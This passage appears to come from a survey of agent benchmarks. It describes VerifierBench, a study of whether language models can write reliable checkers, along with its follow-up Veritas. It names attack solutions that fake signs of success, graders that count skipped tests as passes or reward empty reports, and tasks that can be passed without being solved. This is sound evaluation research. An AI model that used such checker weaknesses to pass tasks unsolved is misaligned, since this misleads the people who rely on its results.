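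Vetto has an interest in finding faults because it is promoting its own way of making such tasks. Results on its 50 tasks also can't show how much the faults distorted the original scores, since both the programs and the tests differ. Duplicate tests would mainly affect the average share of tests passed, because repeating a test doesn't change whether a program passes all of them. Leaks and opportunities to cheat could raise the number of fully solved tasks as well.

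## VerifierBench: whether language models can write reliable checkers

ProgramBench lets a language model write the tests, but it has a working program to try them on. Many tasks come without one. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked whether an agent can then write a reliable checker, a program that accepts every valid solution to a task and rejects the invalid ones. In their study, published in October 2026, the agent gets the same instructions and environment as someone who has to solve the task. It doesn't get a reference solution or the benchmark's own tests. (An unrelated dataset in *CompassVerifier* (2025), also called VerifierBench, covers answers to reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions.)

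### Why a checker is harder to write than a solution

An agent can solve a task by finding one valid solution, but a checker has to recognise all of them. The Berkeley leaderboard's sales-tax request, for example, has 20,736 correct answers, and a checker has to accept every one. The checker's author has to work out which features of a solution are required and which the agent can choose, and requests rarely list the free choices.

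Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. Prime factors, for example, are easy to confirm because a right answer has a short, complete definition. A request to exchange earbuds has no such definition, because its requirements are spread across the customer's wishes, the shop's rules and the tool descriptions.

### 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions

The tasks come from six existing benchmarks.

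| Type | Source | Tasks | Valid solutions | Invalid solutions | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | Berkeley leaderboard, ACEBench | 95 | 734 | 2,214 | The text of the calls and a parsed copy |
| State | τ²-Bench, AppWorld, AgentDojo | 80 | 642 | 769 | A record of the actions, or in AppWorld the solution's code |
| Code | SWE-bench Verified | 47 | 190 | 444 | A patch and a copy of the project |

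Each task has several hidden solutions for the checker to judge, of four kinds:

- The 222 reference solutions come from the original benchmarks.
- The 1,344 valid variants also meet every requirement. In 840 of them only the presentation differs, and the other 504 use a different implementation or series of steps.
- The 2,629 ordinary errors include unfinished work, slightly wrong values and changes that break something else.
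- The 798 attacks try to deceive the checker, for instance by faking a sign of success.

Nineteen models wrote one checker per task, all using the same agent software, Pi. They had up to 90 minutes for each checker and could test their drafts on solutions they made up.

### Six checks on the benchmark itself

The experiment needs correct labels for the hidden solutions. Yin and colleagues labelled each solution when they made it, then screened the labels and the original benchmarks' checkers together. They call the procedure Verifier4Verifier.

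1. **Replay.** The original checker judges every solution, and the researchers investigate any verdict that differs from the label.
2. **Repeatability.** The checker must give the same verdict when it judges the same solution again.
3. **Provenance.** Every recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact versions of the solution and the checker.
4. **Consistent labels.** If two solutions look identical to the checker, they can't have opposite labels.
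5. **Trivial checkers.** The solutions must expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation testing.** The solutions must reveal when someone has disabled part of the checker.

Mutation testing measures the quality of a set of tests by making small, deliberate changes to a program and counting how many of the changed versions, called "mutants", the tests detect. Siddeeq and colleagues used this method on the *CodeAssay* solutions, making 4,008 changes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes mutation testing as a stronger standard than code coverage, because tests can run a line of code without detecting that it is wrong.

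VerifierBench mutates the checker and uses the hidden solutions as its tests. Suppose a checker compares a tool call's function name and purchase amount, and a mutant compares only the function name. A solution whose only error is the amount detects this change, because the original rejects it and the mutant accepts it. If every invalid solution had the wrong function name, the two versions would always agree, and the benchmark couldn't show whether a model's checker checked the amount.

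The researchers applied 1,410 such changes across the 222 tasks, and the solutions detected all of them. Most were blunt, such as removing a check or making it always succeed, so the solutions might still miss subtler mistakes.

### Defects in the original benchmarks

The screening began with 267 tasks and excluded 45 because of faults in the original benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks excluded | Fault |
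|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | The program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | If the browser failed to start, the checker treated the web page as safe |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Repeated runs gave opposite verdicts on the same solution |
| Berkeley leaderboard | 5 | The answer key contradicted the rules on default arguments |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | The grader misread the test output and gave full marks to an empty report |

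A skipped test checks nothing, so counting it as a pass can reward a solution that doesn't work. The fault affected so many tasks because they shared one program for reading results. The other two Terminal-Bench tasks also had faults, so VerifierBench was left with no tasks from Terminal-Bench.

Outside Terminal-Bench, the screening excluded only 8 of 230 tasks (3.5%), but this is a poor estimate of how many of the remaining tasks are sound. It excluded 3 of 50 tasks (6%) from SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The difference probably comes from the choice of solutions. In one Django task that Yin and colleagues describe, all four valid solutions are either the reference fix or a superficial variation of it. Such solutions can't expose a test that, like the pylint one, requires the developers' own function name.

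### How the score works

The score combines two rates, both in percent:

score = true positive rate + true negative rate − 100

The true positive rate is the share of valid solutions that the checker accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of invalid ones that it rejects. Both are averages over the 222 tasks, and a checker that crashes or never arrives earns nothing. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones, so its score is 67.4 + 94.6 − 100 = 62.0. (The published figure is 62.1, because the researchers rounded only at the end.)

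A perfect checker scores 100. One that accepts everything (100 + 0 − 100) or rejects everything (0 + 100 − 100) scores 0.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
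| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

These six include the best and worst of the 19 models. All 19 were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

The agent software also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2, the best result in the study, when it used Anthropic's Claude Code instead of Pi. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 when it used OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of model and agent software wrote its checkers only once, so small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence of a real difference.

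### Tool calls, states and code

The weakness at accepting valid solutions was mostly confined to state and code tasks.

| Type | Valid solutions accepted, average of 19 models | Invalid solutions rejected, average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

Tool calls are short and their descriptions define most of what can vary, which probably makes them easier to check. On state tasks, where an agent can reach the same result in many ways, every model's checkers accepted fewer than half of the valid solutions.

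Few attacks succeeded, but that can be misleading, because a checker that rejects nearly everything also rejects most attacks. On state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted none of the attacks and only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

### Most false rejections come from useless checkers

Most checkers accepted either all the valid solutions or none, although the average rates suggest that a typical checker is somewhat too strict. Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a second set of 222 checkers at low reasoning effort. Of these, 123 accepted every valid solution, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none.

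Seventy-five of the 76 rejected every solution of either kind. They produced 551 of the 587 false rejections in that set (93.9%). For the nine models with detailed records from the main experiment, this share ranged from 87.9% to 96.0%.

Checkers like these also inflate the true negative rate, since each one rejects every invalid solution to its task. Some may do so without evaluating any solution, because if a checker hits an internal error and returns "fail", the benchmark counts that as a rejection.

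### A checker that forbids a permitted query

One of these useless checkers was for a banking task from τ²-Bench. The agent has to submit a customer's credit card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. It may use a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes without changing the database.

GPT-6 Astra wanted its checker to reject solutions that made unrelated changes, so it listed the tools a solution could use. It left the dispute lookup off the list. In simplified form, with invented names, the check works like this:

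```python
allowed = ["find_customer", "submit_application", "record_reason"]

for call in solution:
    if call.tool not in allowed:
        return "FAIL"
```

The table shows its effect on three solutions, the last of which is also invented.

| Solution | Correct verdict | Result of this check |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the application and records the reason | Accept | Continues to the next check |
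| Looks up past disputes first, then does the same | Accept | Rejects |
| Does the same and also closes another account | Reject | Rejects |

All nine valid solutions in the benchmark include the lookup, and the checker rejected them without examining what they did to the database. The list seemed sensible because it does catch unwanted changes, as the third row shows. Comparing the database before and after would have caught them too, and a lookup could not have affected that comparison.

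### Why self-testing missed the mistake

GPT-6 Astra tested this checker on its own solution, which was meant to pass. That solution didn't use the dispute lookup, so it couldn't have revealed the problem. The test also failed because the agent had used up its allowed runs in the task's environment. The agent submitted the checker anyway and acknowledged that the testing was incomplete.

To explain particular failures, Yin and colleagues chose and examined 16 faulty checkers that GPT-6 Astra had written. In eight cases, no solution that was meant to pass ever did. In the other eight, the agent's tests succeeded, but only on solutions that shared the checker's mistaken assumption.

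One checker in the second group was for a Django bug. It rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, to stop patches from tampering with the tests. Django also keeps ordinary code in files with that name, and all four valid patches changed one, so the checker rejected them all. The agent had tested the checker with its own patch, which passed because it changed `query.py` instead. More test patches to `query.py` would also have passed, and wrong patches would not have exposed the fault, because the checker should reject them anyway. Another checker by the same model protected the tests without banning the file name. It accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so in this case greater tolerance did not let more errors through.

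Qwen3.7 Plus made a similar mistake on a task about DNA sequences. Its checker treated an omitted argument as empty, although the tool's description gave a default value. Every valid solution in its self-tests supplied the argument, so the tests missed the error. BFCL's checker also ignores defaults, so people can make this mistake too.

The limit on testing explains only part of the problem. Agents could run the environment 20 times per task, for exploring and testing combined. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra with Pi exceeded this limit on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, and its overall score was only 0.5 points higher than at low effort. At low effort, it exceeded the limit on four tasks but still wrote the 75 checkers that rejected everything.

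Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in a checker back to the task's instructions, then testing it with a solution that differs in a permitted way. They have not measured how much this would help.

### What unaided checkers would do to a benchmark

The VerifierBench score divided by 100 equals 1 − r − a, where r is the checker's false rejection rate and a is its false acceptance rate. When such a checker is used to grade two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by this factor.

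With GPT-6 Astra's rates, a model that truly solves 80% of the tasks would score about 55%, and one that solves 60% would score about 43%. The 20-point gap between them would shrink to about 12 points, and to less than 6 on state tasks alone. The benchmark could also look harder than it is because faulty checkers lowered the scores. These figures assume that real attempts resemble the solutions in VerifierBench.

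Better instructions reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave an agent a list of the evidence its checker would receive, a library of rules from fields such as banking, and nine principles for writing checkers. One principle is to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, the resulting checkers accepted 45% of the reference solutions, compared with 30% to 42% for checkers written by seven ordinary agents using the same model.

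The principles mattered more than the extra information. Without the principles, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Its agreement with the official verdicts on τ²-Bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An ordinary agent with neither the information nor the principles reached 0.56.

Two of the tasks show when a checker does not need a reference solution. In one, a program must locate damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. An ordinary agent's checker accepted a placeholder that always answered with the centre of the plate. The Veritas checker altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and rejected the placeholder for missing the first. The checker's author knew the answers because the author had made the problems, as in program-first construction.

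In the other task, a program must predict which positions in six proteins have an unnamed feature. Two ordinary agents guessed the answers and built the guesses into their checkers, which then rejected the reference solution. The Veritas checkers tested only the format and whether each predicted position held the right kind of amino acid. They judged all seven test solutions correctly, but such loose checks would probably accept a plausible wrong prediction, and none of the seven was one.

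### How much a reference solution helps

Benchmark makers often have an advantage over the agents in VerifierBench because they have a reference solution. EvalPlus, AutoCodeBench and *TestJack* all use one to produce or filter their tests. Running a checker once on the reference solution is enough to catch one that rejects everything.

In GPT-6 Astra's second set of checkers, removing the 75 that rejected everything could raise the score from 59 to about 89. The remaining 147 would accept about 97% of the valid solutions and reject about 92% of the invalid ones.

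Discarding those checkers would also change what the benchmark covers, because most of the tasks lost would be state tasks, in which an agent has to change something over several steps. State tasks account for about three quarters of GPT-6 Astra's false rejections in the main experiment when each task has equal weight. Repairing the checkers would keep these tasks in the benchmark. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, they had a language model loosen any new test that rejected an equivalent version of the correct fix.

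Tests based on a reference solution can also inherit its mistakes, as can happen in AutoCodeBench. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) gives an example from the scientific library SciPy. The researchers deliberately reversed a check for a missing setting, and a generated test then required the resulting error.

Running a correct reference solution through a checker can't show whether the checker also accepts wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues audited the official checkers of six benchmarks and found that they were more often too lenient than too strict. For DeepSWE, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks, though some of the missing blocks may not have mattered much. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong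 Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* that 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks could be passed without being solved.

Benchmark makers can also use a reference solution to test a checker, by making some changes that break the solution and others that leave it correct. For τ²-Bench, Zhang and colleagues removed a step or changed a value slightly, which should make a checker reject the result. They also added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, which should make no difference. The official checkers accepted all the harmless changes, but in 33 of 146 tasks they accepted at least one wrong solution. The credit-card checker rejected an extra lookup, so the same test could have exposed its mistake before anyone used it.
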